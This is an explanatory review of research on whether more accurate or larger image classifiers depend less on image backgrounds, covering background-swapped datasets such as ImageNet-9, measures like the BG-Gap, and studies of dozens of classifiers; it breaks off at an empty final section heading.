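# Do more accurate and larger image classifiers rely less on backgrounds?

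## How background-swapped images measure what a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The best-known list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are narrow, such as ladybug, leaf beetle and acoustic guitar, and more than a hundred are dog breeds. Researchers train a classifier on one part of the collection and test it on another, the validation images. A classifier's ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation images it labels correctly, and researchers have used this measure to track much of the field's progress for over a decade.

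ImageNet accuracy measures how often a classifier is correct, but not how it reaches its answers. Objects tend to appear in particular scenes, such as cars on roads and insects on leaves, so a classifier can recognize an insect from the insect itself, the leaf, or both. If one classifier responded only to the insect and another only to the leaf, both would score 100% on a test set in which every insect sits on a leaf and nothing else does. Adding more photographs of this kind would not distinguish them. Wang and Lu (2026) note in *Inference Dynamics* that classifiers can reach high benchmark accuracy using background cues that fail when conditions change, so researchers have begun to ask what evidence supports an answer as well as whether it is correct.

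Background reliance is how much a classifier's answer depends on the scene around the object. Researchers disagree about whether it decreases as classifiers become more accurate, get larger or train on more data. They measure it using images in which the object and the background suggest different answers.

The setting has a simple formal statement in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Let x be an image and m a mask of the same size, with the value 1 on the pixels of the object and 0 everywhere else. The foreground is x ⊙ m and the background is x ⊙ (1 − m), where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The foreground determines the correct label. The background determines some other attribute, say "leafy", which in the training photographs happens to accompany the label "insect". A composite, or background-swapped image, takes its foreground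 from one photograph, x₁, and its background from another, x₂:

x′ = x₁ ⊙ m₁ + x₂ ⊙ (1 − m₁)

In background-swapped images, the experimenter decides whether the label and scene match. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a car cut from its photograph and pasted once onto clouds and once onto the sea. The correct answer is "car" both times, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new background caused the change.

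Such a change does not always mean the classifier is bad. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that people use context too, and may be unable to name a blurry or distorted object without it. Relying on backgrounds is a problem mainly when objects appear in places where the classifier's training photographs rarely showed them.

### The construction of ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, the dataset used in much of this research. They grouped ImageNet's narrow classes under common ancestors in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and kept nine groups: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore (other than dogs), insect, instrument, primate and fish. The groups cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ranging from 16 classes for fish to 116 for dog. Each group nevertheless has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total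 of 4,050 test images.

The labels are broad because there were too few usable photographs to fill narrow classes. Cutting out an object requires knowing where it is, and only some ImageNet photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks the object's position. Xiao and colleagues kept images with exactly one box and outlined the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rough indication of where the object is, models the colours of the object and its surroundings, and redraws the boundary between them until it stops changing. The outlines are imperfect, so in the test set the team removed by hand the cut-outs that missed the object or still included much of the old background.

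They then made several versions of each photograph. The table describes the versions of one photograph, an insect on a leaf. The scenes in the last column are only examples.

| Version | Object | Background | What becomes of the insect on its leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | unchanged | unchanged | the photograph as taken |
| ONLY-FG | cut-out | black | the insect on black |
| ONLY-BG-T | covered with pieces of background | unchanged | the leaf, with more leaf where the insect was |
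| MIXED-SAME | cut-out | from another image of the same class | the insect on a flower from another insect photograph |
| MIXED-RAND | cut-out | from an image of a random class | the insect on a lawn from a dog photograph |
| MIXED-NEXT | cut-out | from an image of the next class in the list | the insect on a stage from an instrument photograph |

The correct answer is "insect" in every row, even for ONLY-BG-T, where no insect remains.

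The T in ONLY-BG-T stands for "tiled". Xiao and colleagues took the largest horizontal or vertical strip that lay wholly outside the bounding box, repeated it until it filled the frame, and used the result to cover the object. A neural network could have produced a more natural filling, but they decided against one because it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would restore the cue they wanted to remove. The random backgrounds in the composites also come from ONLY-BG-T, so a pasted object does not appear alongside the background's original object. Two other versions remove the object more crudely. ONLY-BG-B puts a black rectangle over the bounding box, and NO-FG blackens the object's exact shape, which leaves its silhouette visible.

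In MIXED-RAND, the background comes from a class chosen at random from all nine, so it gives no information about the object's class, though the two sometimes match by chance. In MIXED-NEXT, the background always comes from one particular wrong class for each object class. Every insect, for example, appears in front of an instrument scene, so a classifier that follows the background will consistently label insects as instruments.

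A standard ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-9 has only nine, so the classifier's output has to be converted. A simple rule is to take the most probable of the 1,000 classes and look up its group. "Ladybug" then counts as "insect", and any answer from the 630 classes outside the nine groups counts as an error. *DECAF* (You, 2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all classes within each group and takes the group with the largest sum. Li scores broad labels for a different set of photographs in the same way. The two rules can give different answers. If a classifier gives 0.35 to acoustic guitar, 0.30 to ladybug and 0.25 to leaf beetle, the first rule gives "instrument", while the second gives "insect", by 0.55 to 0.35. A third option is to train a new nine-class output layer on top of a frozen network, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on learning from images and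 text, does with the ORIGINAL training images. Accuracies obtained by different methods are not strictly comparable.

Under all of these rules, confusing two ImageNet classes that share an ImageNet-9 label doesn't count as an error, although it does on ImageNet. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) gives the example of toucans and flamingos, which are both labeled "bird" in ImageNet-9.

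### The BG-Gap and its control

The main measure that Xiao and colleagues derive from these versions is the BG-Gap, in percentage points:

BG-Gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND

Subtracting accuracy on MIXED-RAND from accuracy on MIXED-SAME measures reliance on backgrounds better than subtracting it from accuracy on ORIGINAL, the untouched photographs, because composites differ from photographs in more than their backgrounds. They have rough edges where GrabCut went wrong, and a thin rim of the old background may remain around the object. Rough edges could lower a classifier's accuracy on MIXED-RAND even if it ignored backgrounds altogether. MIXED-SAME has the same flaws, and its backgrounds went through the same tiling, but they still fit the object's class. The subtraction therefore cancels the effects of what the two sets share and, ideally, leaves the effect of the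 class signal in the background.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Let a classifier score 95% on ORIGINAL, 87% on MIXED-SAME and 75% on MIXED-RAND. The full loss from photograph to random background is 20 points, and it splits into two parts:

ORIGINAL − MIXED-RAND = (ORIGINAL − MIXED-SAME) + (MIXED-SAME − MIXED-RAND)

The first bracket, 8 points, is the accuracy lost by pasting an object onto a background of its own class. The second, 12 points, is the BG-Gap. This split depends on MIXED-SAME being a fair control, but defects in the composite images may not cancel completely.

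### Other measures

Many papers still report the full drop in accuracy from original to swapped images. *LeVLJEPA* reports the drops from ORIGINAL to MIXED-SAME and to MIXED-RAND, and the difference between them is the BG-Gap. If a paper reports only the drop to random backgrounds, its measure of background reliance includes the accuracy lost to pasting, so a classifier may look less reliant on backgrounds merely because it handles bad edges better.

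Background-only accuracy is accuracy on images without the object, such as those in ONLY-BG-T. *Hard ImageNet Dataset* describes a benchmark with the same logic: accuracy should fall when the object is removed, and if it stays high, the classifier must have been using something else. With nine equally frequent classes, random guessing gives 11.1%, so only accuracy above that level indicates usable signal. Some of that signal may still come from the object, since the size of the covered rectangle hints at the object's size. A more basic limit is that background-only accuracy shows what a classifier can get from a scene when the object is missing, which may differ from what it uses when the object is present. For example, it might associate a bare leaf with insects but not use the leaf when an insect is in view.

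Object-only accuracy is the share of images a classifier gets right when it sees the object without its scene. ONLY-FG puts the object on black, which may itself be an odd background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) therefore shows each object on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variation is stronger than fine variation, as in natural images. Li uses flat grey. A high score means that the classifier can recognize the object alone, but it might still get the object wrong against a misleading scene.

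The measures so far are averages over a test set, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a new background makes one correct answer wrong and one wrong answer correct, the BG-Gap stays the same, although the background determined both answers. You's measure assesses each image separately. An image shows background reliance if the classifier names the object correctly on a same-class background and then, on a random-class background, either changes its answer or gives the true class a probability at least 0.20 lower. Bersch and colleagues use a graded scale instead of only "same" and "random" backgrounds. They rank the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how far apart they lie in the final layers of ten trained classifiers, paste objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes, and measure how accuracy changes.

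Percentage-point changes are hard to compare between classifiers of different accuracy. A rise from 50% to 52% removes 4% of the errors, while a rise from 96% to 98% removes half of them. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, reflect this difference, rising by about 0.08 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Whether measured background reliance falls as accuracy rises can therefore depend on which scale a researcher uses.

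### What "scale" refers to

Claims about larger classifiers conflate several quantities. One is the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Another is the number of training images, including those used in pretraining, when a network learns from a large dataset before researchers adapt it to the task of interest. A third is the breadth of labels. A network may learn to distinguish nine classes or 1,000, or it may learn from captions with no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions, can classify a photograph without task-specific training by comparing it with a short text for each class.

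ImageNet accuracy tends to rise with each of these factors, and also with better training methods at a fixed size. Published classifiers differ in nearly all respects at once, so we cannot tell from a trend with accuracy which factor produced it.

Experiments can separate the effects of some of these factors. Xiao and colleagues took 16 ImageNet classes from each of their nine groups, 144 in total, and merged the labels in steps until nine remained, keeping the training images the same. In another experiment, they varied the number of training images from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size. Neither experiment tests the effect of the number of parameters, which would require training networks of different sizes on identical data.

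### Three views

Some researchers hold that classifiers rely less on backgrounds as they improve, and they can cite Xiao and colleagues' finding that the BG-Gap narrows as ImageNet accuracy rises. Others hold that a better classifier extracts more from both the object and the background, such as an insect and the leaf it sits on. On this view, the classifier loses less accuracy in a swap because the insect now outweighs the leaf, even though the leaf counts for as much as before. A third view is that scale alone does not remove the reliance, however many images or captions are used in training. Bersch and colleagues say this of CLIP, which still relies on visual context despite being trained with language. The first two views both predict a smaller BG-Gap, so the dispute between them is partly one of interpretation, and more accuracy figures of the same kind would not settle it.

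## The case that more accurate classifiers depend less on backgrounds

ImageNet accuracy could have risen over the years because networks got better at recognizing objects, or because they got better at guessing objects from the scenes in which they usually appear. In the second case, much of the progress would vanish when objects appeared in unusual places. Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of this by plotting the accuracy of a series of ImageNet-trained networks on each version of ImageNet-9 against their ImageNet accuracy.

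### The trend on ImageNet-9

More accurate networks did better on all three versions: MIXED-SAME, where the scene fits the object, and MIXED-RAND and MIXED-NEXT, where it does not. If better use of scenes had driven the progress, they should have gained on MIXED-SAME but gained little or even lost accuracy on the other two. The lines of best fit for the three versions also moved closer together as ImageNet accuracy rose, so the BG-Gap tended to shrink, as did the extra loss from consistently wrong backgrounds in MIXED-NEXT. Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds, and that a network may not have to give up benchmark accuracy to become less sensitive to them. They kept the first conclusion in the abstract when they published the paper at a machine learning conference in 2021.

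Exact figures are available for five of the networks, all trained on ImageNet. MobileNet-v3 is a small network designed for phones, and WRN-50x2 is a wider version of ResNet-50.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | MIXED-SAME (%) | MIXED-RAND (%) | BG-Gap (points) | Background-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
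| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| WRN-50x2 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 20.6 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 12.1 points on ImageNet, 15.7 on MIXED-SAME and 21.5 on MIXED-RAND. The improvement is largest where the background doesn't help identify the object. The BG-Gap falls from 13.6 to 7.8 points.

The gap does not fall steadily as accuracy rises, however. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, and both networks with higher ImageNet accuracy have larger ones. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.4 points in ImageNet accuracy but by 5.9 points in their gaps, which is about as much as the whole fall from the first row to the last. With 4,050 test images in each version, the standard error of a BG-Gap is about 0.9 points if we treat the two versions as separate samples. Sampling error is therefore unlikely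 to explain the 5.9-point difference, and something other than ImageNet accuracy probably does.

Five networks is also a small sample. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the BG-Gap in the table is −0.7, where −1 would mean that the gap falls every time accuracy rises. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would still occur in 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five gaps, or about 12% of the time. MobileNet-v3 accounts for most of the range in accuracy, since the other four networks are within 2.8 points of one another.

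A second group of networks makes the case somewhat stronger, because they were all trained on the same images and differences in training data cannot explain the result. Xiao and colleagues trained five architectures themselves on IN-9L, which contains all the ImageNet photographs of the nine groups, including those without a bounding box. They describe a single set of training settings, so the architecture was the main difference between the networks. From least to most accurate on the ORIGINAL photographs, the networks were AlexNet (86.7% accuracy, with a BG-Gap of 22.0 points), ShuffleNet (95.7%, 17.3 points), ResNet-50 (96.3%, 14.3 points), WRN-50x2 (97.2%, 12.6 points) and VGG16-BN (97.6%, 13.0 points). The BG-Gap falls at every step except the last.

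Two architectures appear in both groups, and comparing them shows that networks with similar accuracy can have very different gaps. ResNet-50 scores 96.2% on ORIGINAL when trained on ImageNet and 96.3% when trained on IN-9L, but its BG-Gap is 6.0 points with ImageNet training and 14.3 with IN-9L training. Nearly all of the difference comes from MIXED-SAME, where the ImageNet network scores 82.3% and the IN-9L network 89.9%. On random backgrounds they score 76.3% and 75.6%. The IN-9L network therefore has the larger gap because it benefits more from a fitting background, not because a random one hurts it more. The ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes and the IN-9L network among nine, which may explain part of this. Xiao and colleagues left the cause open.

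They also found that background-only accuracy tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy, which fits the first view less well. In the table, it rises from 15.7% for MobileNet-v3 to 20.6% for DPN-92. Among the networks trained on IN-9L, it rose from 41.5% to 45.7%. It grew more slowly, in percentage points, than accuracy on any of the three mixed versions. The more accurate networks were therefore better at identifying the class from the background alone, and also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. A defender of the first view can reply that a network may seldom use this ability when an object is in view. That reply depends on the BG-Gap being the better measure of reliance, which the second view disputes.

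A classifier that depends less on backgrounds may still depend on them heavily. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made a standard network predict the background's class. Some insect backgrounds made a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. A network with a BG-Gap of 6 or 8 points may therefore lose fairly little accuracy on average but do very badly on the worst backgrounds.

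### Forty classifiers on their hardest backgrounds

Li tested many more classifiers, over a wider range of accuracy and with different photographs. Li mainly wanted to know whether backgrounds that are hard for one set of classifiers are also hard for others, and so measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on hard backgrounds. These losses can be compared with the classifiers' ImageNet accuracy.

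The 40 classifiers come from timm, a public library of trained networks. Li drew one from each of 40 architecture families, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. The photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection with each object's outline marked. Li used 100 cut-outs of each of eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and 100 crops of each of eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). Each cut-out appears once on every kind of background, always centred and at the same size. This gives 6,400 composites, 100 for each of the 64 combinations of object and background.

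A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, for example truck to sea and airplane to building. There are 40,320 possible pairings. To find the hardest, Li sorted the classifiers by ImageNet accuracy, took them two neighbours at a time, and tossed a coin to decide which of the two went into the half that would choose the pairing and which into the half that would be tested on it. Both halves therefore contain weak and strong classifiers. For an object f and a background b, Li calculated the background effect e(f, b), the average over the choosing half of

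(accuracy on f pasted onto b) − (accuracy on f pasted onto flat grey).

The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest sum of these effects over the eight objects. Li then measured a drop for each classifier in the other half:

drop = mean accuracy over 200 random pairings − accuracy on the hardest pairing

MobileNetV3-Small, for example, scored 33.1% on average over the random pairings and 23.2% on the hardest, a drop of 9.9 points.

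All pairings use the same cut-outs and background crops, and differ only in which cut-out is pasted onto which background. Rough edges and poor crops therefore occur equally on both sides of the subtraction. Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and compared the result with the untouched photograph. A classifier failed this check if its number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The main results exclude the classifiers that failed.

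The drop measures how much the choice of background matters to a classifier. Li compared random pairings, some of which happen to fit, with a deliberately bad one, whereas the BG-Gap compares fitting backgrounds with random ones. The worst background for an object can be common or rare. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, yet a building lowered accuracy on airplanes more than any of the other seven backgrounds did. The sea was the worst background for trucks and appears in only 2% of truck photographs.

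On the first set of photographs, 18 of the 20 classifiers passed the pasting check, and their mean accuracy fell from 49.8% over random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 7.4 points. But Li used the same photographs to choose that pairing from 40,320 candidates, and a pairing chosen this way will look harder than it is, partly because of chance features of those images. A lower bound that accounts for the search is only 1.3 points, below the 3 points Li had set in advance as the smallest drop that would count. Li then got stronger evidence by testing the same pairing on 1,600 new photographs. Fourteen classifiers passed the check, and their mean accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set gave a drop of 7.1 points.

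Every classifier that passed the check lost accuracy on the hardest pairing, but the weaker ones lost much more. The rank correlation between a classifier's drop and its ImageNet accuracy was −0.91 across 18 classifiers on the first set of photographs and −0.80 across 14 on the second. This is much stronger evidence for the first view than a correlation of −0.7 across five networks. Li calculated both correlations after seeing the results for both sets, so they do not test a prediction made beforehand. However, a correlation that appears on two separate sets of photographs is unlikely to be an accident of the images.

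The table gives the drops of seven of the tested classifiers on the second set of photographs. The last column gives the range of the middle 90% of the values that Li obtained by repeatedly resampling the photographs.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Range under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 8.1 to 14.7 |
| FBNetV3-D | 78.7 | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.1 |
| XCiT-S24 | 82.6 | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.6 |
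| ReXNet-R 2.0x | 82.6 | 7.7 | 4.0 to 11.4 |
| FocalNet-B | 83.8 | 1.8 | −1.7 to 5.3 |
| MaxxViT-V2 Base | 86.6 | 2.4 | −0.9 to 6.1 |
| EVA Giant | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 to 8.1 |

As on ImageNet-9, there are exceptions to the trend. XCiT-S24 and ReXNet-R have the same ImageNet accuracy, but ReXNet-R lost more than twice as much. EVA Giant, the most accurate of all 40 classifiers, lost more than FocalNet-B, which is 5 points less accurate. The ranges are wide enough that some of these differences could disappear with other photographs. On the first set, EVA Giant lost 1.7 points and FocalNet-B lost 4.0.

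### Which classifiers come out ahead

Since less accurate classifiers lose a lot of accuracy on hard backgrounds and more accurate ones lose little, their order should stay mostly the same on those backgrounds, with the strong ones further ahead. Li's comparison of pairs of classifiers supports this. Li counted one classifier as reliably ahead of another if the lower bound of its lead in accuracy over all 64 combinations was above zero. This was true of 127 of the 153 pairs on the first set of photographs and 79 of the 91 pairs on the second. Li counted a lead as reversed only if the former leader was more than 2 points behind on the hardest pairing, even at the most favourable end of its range. No lead on either set met that condition.

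Some pairs changed places by smaller or less certain margins. For example, VGG-16 was 2.5 points ahead of XCiT-S24 over all combinations on the first set but 4.5 points behind on the hardest pairing. There were ten such changes among the reliable leads, eight on the first set and two on the second. In all ten, the classifier that moved ahead had the higher ImageNet accuracy, as the first view predicts. The ten changes are not independent observations, however, because the pairs overlap, with XCiT-S24 alone accounting for four of them.

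ImageNet accuracy also predicts accuracy on the hardest pairing at least as well as it predicts overall accuracy. After converting accuracies to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, Li found a correlation with ImageNet accuracy of 0.87 over all 64 combinations of the second set and 0.93 on the hardest pairing. That increase is within the range of chance. The correlation on the easiest pairing was only 0.66, and this decrease is outside the range of chance. Backgrounds that make classification easier seem to hide some of the differences between strong and weak classifiers.

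It is uncertain how far this applies beyond Li's eight objects, because two of them account for most of the drop. On the second set, accuracy on airplanes was 22.9 points lower on buildings than on random backgrounds, and accuracy on trucks was 13.9 points lower on the sea. The overall drop of 6.6 points is an average over the eight objects, so these two combinations contribute 4.6 points of it. Dogs on the sky contribute almost nothing, and accuracy on cars was slightly higher on clouds than on random backgrounds. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the hardest pairing of the remaining objects and backgrounds lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. The correlation between drop and ImageNet accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how well classifiers recognize airplanes in front of buildings and trucks in front of the sea.

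The way Li grouped the labels may contribute to the unevenness. The label "dog" covers 118 ImageNet classes, so a classifier that confuses one breed with another still gets the answer right, while "airplane" corresponds to a single class. But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because "train" also corresponds to a single class, and no background lowered accuracy on trains by more than 4 points compared with grey.

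### Accuracy, training data and cause

Strong classifiers often have more training data, which might explain their smaller drops. Li used the documentation of the 20 tested classifiers to divide them into 15 trained only on the standard ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes and five trained on additional images. On the second set of photographs, the average drop was 7.2 points for the first group and 4.6 points for the second. Li measured these drops from the average over all 64 combinations instead of the random pairings, which changes them only slightly. On the third set, the drops were 7.7 and 3.5 points. The drop remained larger for the first group under resampling on all three sets.

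Five classifiers are too few to establish an effect of training data. Li had required at least ten for any test and therefore reported the smaller group's drop without testing it. The two groups also differ in accuracy. The four most accurate classifiers in the tested half, all at 85.8% or above, had additional training data, and no classifier trained on the standard collection alone exceeded 83.8%. With so little overlap, we can hardly tell the effect of the data from that of whatever else made these classifiers accurate. ReXNet-R is the only classifier with extra data whose accuracy falls within the range of the others. Its drop of 7.7 points is larger than those of XCiT-S24 and CoAtNeXt Nano, which are about as accurate and had no extra data.

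The trend with accuracy does not depend on the extra data, though. Calculated from Li's figures for the 15 classifiers trained on the standard collection alone, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop on the second set of photographs is about −0.85. The 15 include some that failed the pasting check. The more accurate of the 15 tended to lose fewer points when the background changed, as Xiao and colleagues also found for the five networks they trained on IN-9L.

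ImageNet accuracy can help someone choose among published classifiers. In both studies, it was a fair guide to which classifiers would lose the least accuracy on unhelpful backgrounds, even though the studies used different photographs, ways of cutting out objects and comparisons. It is a rough guide for any single choice, since two classifiers with equal ImageNet accuracy can differ by several points in how much they lose. For an application with particular objects and scenes, it would be safer to measure the loss on those directly.

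Neither study shows that raising a network's accuracy makes it rely less on backgrounds. Even networks that share their training images differ in architecture, and Li's also differ in training method. Any of these differences could both raise accuracy and reduce the drop. In that case, raising accuracy another way might not reduce the drop.

The correlations can also be interpreted in different ways, depending on what a small drop means. Li measured drops in percentage points, and the same drops may compare differently on a scale such as log-odds. A classifier with a small drop can also be good at using the scene. Of Li's 40 classifiers, BEiT-3 Large had the smallest drop on the second set of photographs, 0.4 points. When Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on photographs with the objects removed, models of the BEiT family were among those that named the missing object most often.

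## The case that better classifiers read both object and background better

The argument for the second view is that training rewards a network for giving the correct label a higher probability, whether the increase comes from the insect or the leaf. A network with more capacity should therefore learn to use both better. It should classify more images correctly after their backgrounds are swapped, and also do better when shown the leaf alone. If networks had improved by learning to ignore backgrounds, their background-only accuracy should have stayed level or fallen. Testing this view requires measuring both abilities in the same networks.

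### Thirty-two networks in 2020

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) measured what they called background influence and background invariance in 32 ImageNet classifiers, from small networks for phones to large ones trained on about a billion images. Background influence is how well a classifier predicts the correct label from the background when the object is hidden, and background invariance is how well its accuracy holds up when the background changes.

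They started with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and dropped those in which the object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the frame, which left 31,801. They measured background influence by covering the object with a white patch, and invariance by keeping the object and replacing its surroundings with plain white or a texture. The table gives background influence for seven of the networks. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

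| Network | Accuracy on unedited images (%) | Accuracy with the object covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 0.89 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7 | 2.28 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6 | 3.78 |
| ResNeXt-50 (extra data) | 84.6 | 3.75 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x48d (extra data) | 87.4 | 5.88 |

Accuracy with the object covered rises more than sixfold from the first row to the last. This is a gain of only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 on unedited images, but the ratio of right to wrong answers grows about sevenfold with the object covered and only 2.4-fold on unedited images. Xiao and colleagues also found that background-only accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues found that some backgrounds were enough for a given network and every stronger one in the table to classify the image correctly, but not for any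 weaker one.

The more accurate networks also had greater background invariance. All the networks lost accuracy on white and textured backgrounds, but the more accurate ones lost less. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones. Neither kind of background is typical of some other object, so these tests measure how well a network classifies objects without their usual scene more than with a misleading one.

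The evidence that background influence rises is weaker than it looks, because some ImageNet annotations miss part of the object. For example, an annotation may mark only some of the ants in a photograph, so the patch leaves the others visible. Sehwag and colleagues reasoned that such errors affect every network, so they compared each network with ResNet-18 instead of relying on absolute figures. But a stronger network is probably better at recognizing a leftover ant. The accuracies are so low that leftovers in about one image in 17 could in principle account for even the highest figure in the table.

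The patch itself can also act as a cue. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) examined five ImageNet classifiers that average features across a grid of image positions before choosing a label. Karjauv skipped the averaging and read off a label at every position. With a patch over the object, at least one background position still received the correct label in 24.6% of images for EfficientNet, the least accurate of the five, and in 37.9% for MaxViT, the most accurate. The share rose with ImageNet accuracy at every step but one. In a photograph of a garden spider, however, covering the spider changed the label of some web positions from "spider web" to "garden spider". When Karjauv instead erased the spider with an image generator, the web positions kept the label "spider web", and some changed only after the same patch was laid over the empty web, so the patch had caused the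 change. This is only one photograph, but it shows that covering an object can make a background look more informative than it is.

### Backgrounds without patches

Bersch and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset by removing objects from ImageNet validation photographs and filling the holes by inpainting instead of with patches. In inpainting, a neural network generates a plausible continuation of the surroundings. Xiao and colleagues had decided against this method. Bersch and colleagues chose each region by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only the 1,137 scenes that passed inspection. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, CLIP and several families of vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and combine information across them.

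Six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of these empty scenes on average, against 0.1% by chance. The best of the 35 models had the correct class among its first five guesses about 40% of the time, against 0.5% by chance. BEiT and ConvNeXt models scored highest, while CLIP and older convolutional networks such as ResNet and Inception scored lower. BEiT and ConvNeXt models are also generally more accurate on ImageNet than those older networks, so the pattern agrees with Sehwag and colleagues' result. But these families differ in design and pretraining as well as in accuracy.

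About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, nearly nine times as many as when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels. Other wrong answers named the scene, such as "seashore" for a coast. ImageNet has classes for such places, so an answer marked wrong may still describe the background accurately.

Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on objects shown without their scenes than on the original photographs. They conclude that the models rely mainly on the object but benefit from its context. The drop may overstate that benefit, because it also includes any harm from cutting the object out. Li used pasted objects in both conditions and found that accuracy was 5.5 points lower with sky behind an airplane than with flat grey, even though airplanes usually appear against sky.

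### How the distance between object and background works

The main experiment puts object and background in conflict by degrees. It needs a measure of how badly they fit, which Bersch and colleagues took from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class. It multiplies these weights by the features of an image and adds up the results to get the score for that class. If two classes have similar lists, the same images will tend to score highly for both. With uᵢ and uⱼ as the lists for classes i and j, the distance between the classes in one classifier is

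dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens. Bersch and colleagues calculated the distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale by subtracting each classifier's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and averaged them. The averages place related classes close together. For example, the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "holster" are weapons.

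For each background, the 1,000 classes are then ranked by their distance from the class of the object originally in it. If a ladybug had been removed from a leaf, another beetle would rank near the top and an acoustic guitar far down. Bersch and colleagues took 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 kinds of scene, and pasted up to four cut-outs from each of 918 classes onto every background, producing 953,862 composites.

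Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models. Between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, the fall was 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5. To put the models on a fairer scale, Bersch and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each, in which the log-odds of a correct answer change by a fixed amount per rank:

log-odds = a + b × rank

The slope b ranged from −0.00048 to −0.00028, with a mean of −0.00038. At the mean slope, the ratio of right to wrong answers falls by about 4% for every 100 ranks, and by about 31% from one end of the ranking to the other. The steepest slope is 1.7 times the shallowest, whereas the largest fall in percentage points is about twice the smallest. The models therefore look somewhat more alike on log-odds, as we would expect on the second view. This comparison is rough because a single slope does not describe the shape of the curve. A straight line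 through a typical model's accuracies falls by only about 9 points, so the real curve must be steeper near one or both ends than in the middle.

### Larger transformers

One comparison in the dataset comes close to isolating model size. ViT, an early family of vision transformers, has small, base and large versions, each with three to four times the parameters of the one before. In the names below, the letter gives the version and the number gives the patch width in pixels. Bersch and colleagues measured each model's fall in accuracy twice, once with distances from the model's own last layer and once with the average distances from other classifiers' last layers.

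| Model | Fall with own distances (points) | Fall with others' distances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B/16, larger input image | 7.9 | 8.7 |

Going from a small to a base model reduces the fall in accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but going from base to large makes no consistent difference. Patch size matters about as much. ViT-B/32, a base model that uses larger patches, loses as much accuracy as the small model.

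The step from small to base fits poorly with the strict form of the second view, in which the background counts for as much as before. The base model was less sensitive to a mismatched background than the small one, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. On a sample of 75,000 composites, the small, base and large models had accuracies of 46.3%, 57.2% and 58.7%. These are all near the middle of the range, where the two scales give similar results. Combining these accuracies with the falls in the first column gives declines in log-odds of roughly 0.55, 0.40 and 0.39. With one model of each size, we can't tell whether other families would show the same step.

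### Whether the decline is an artefact

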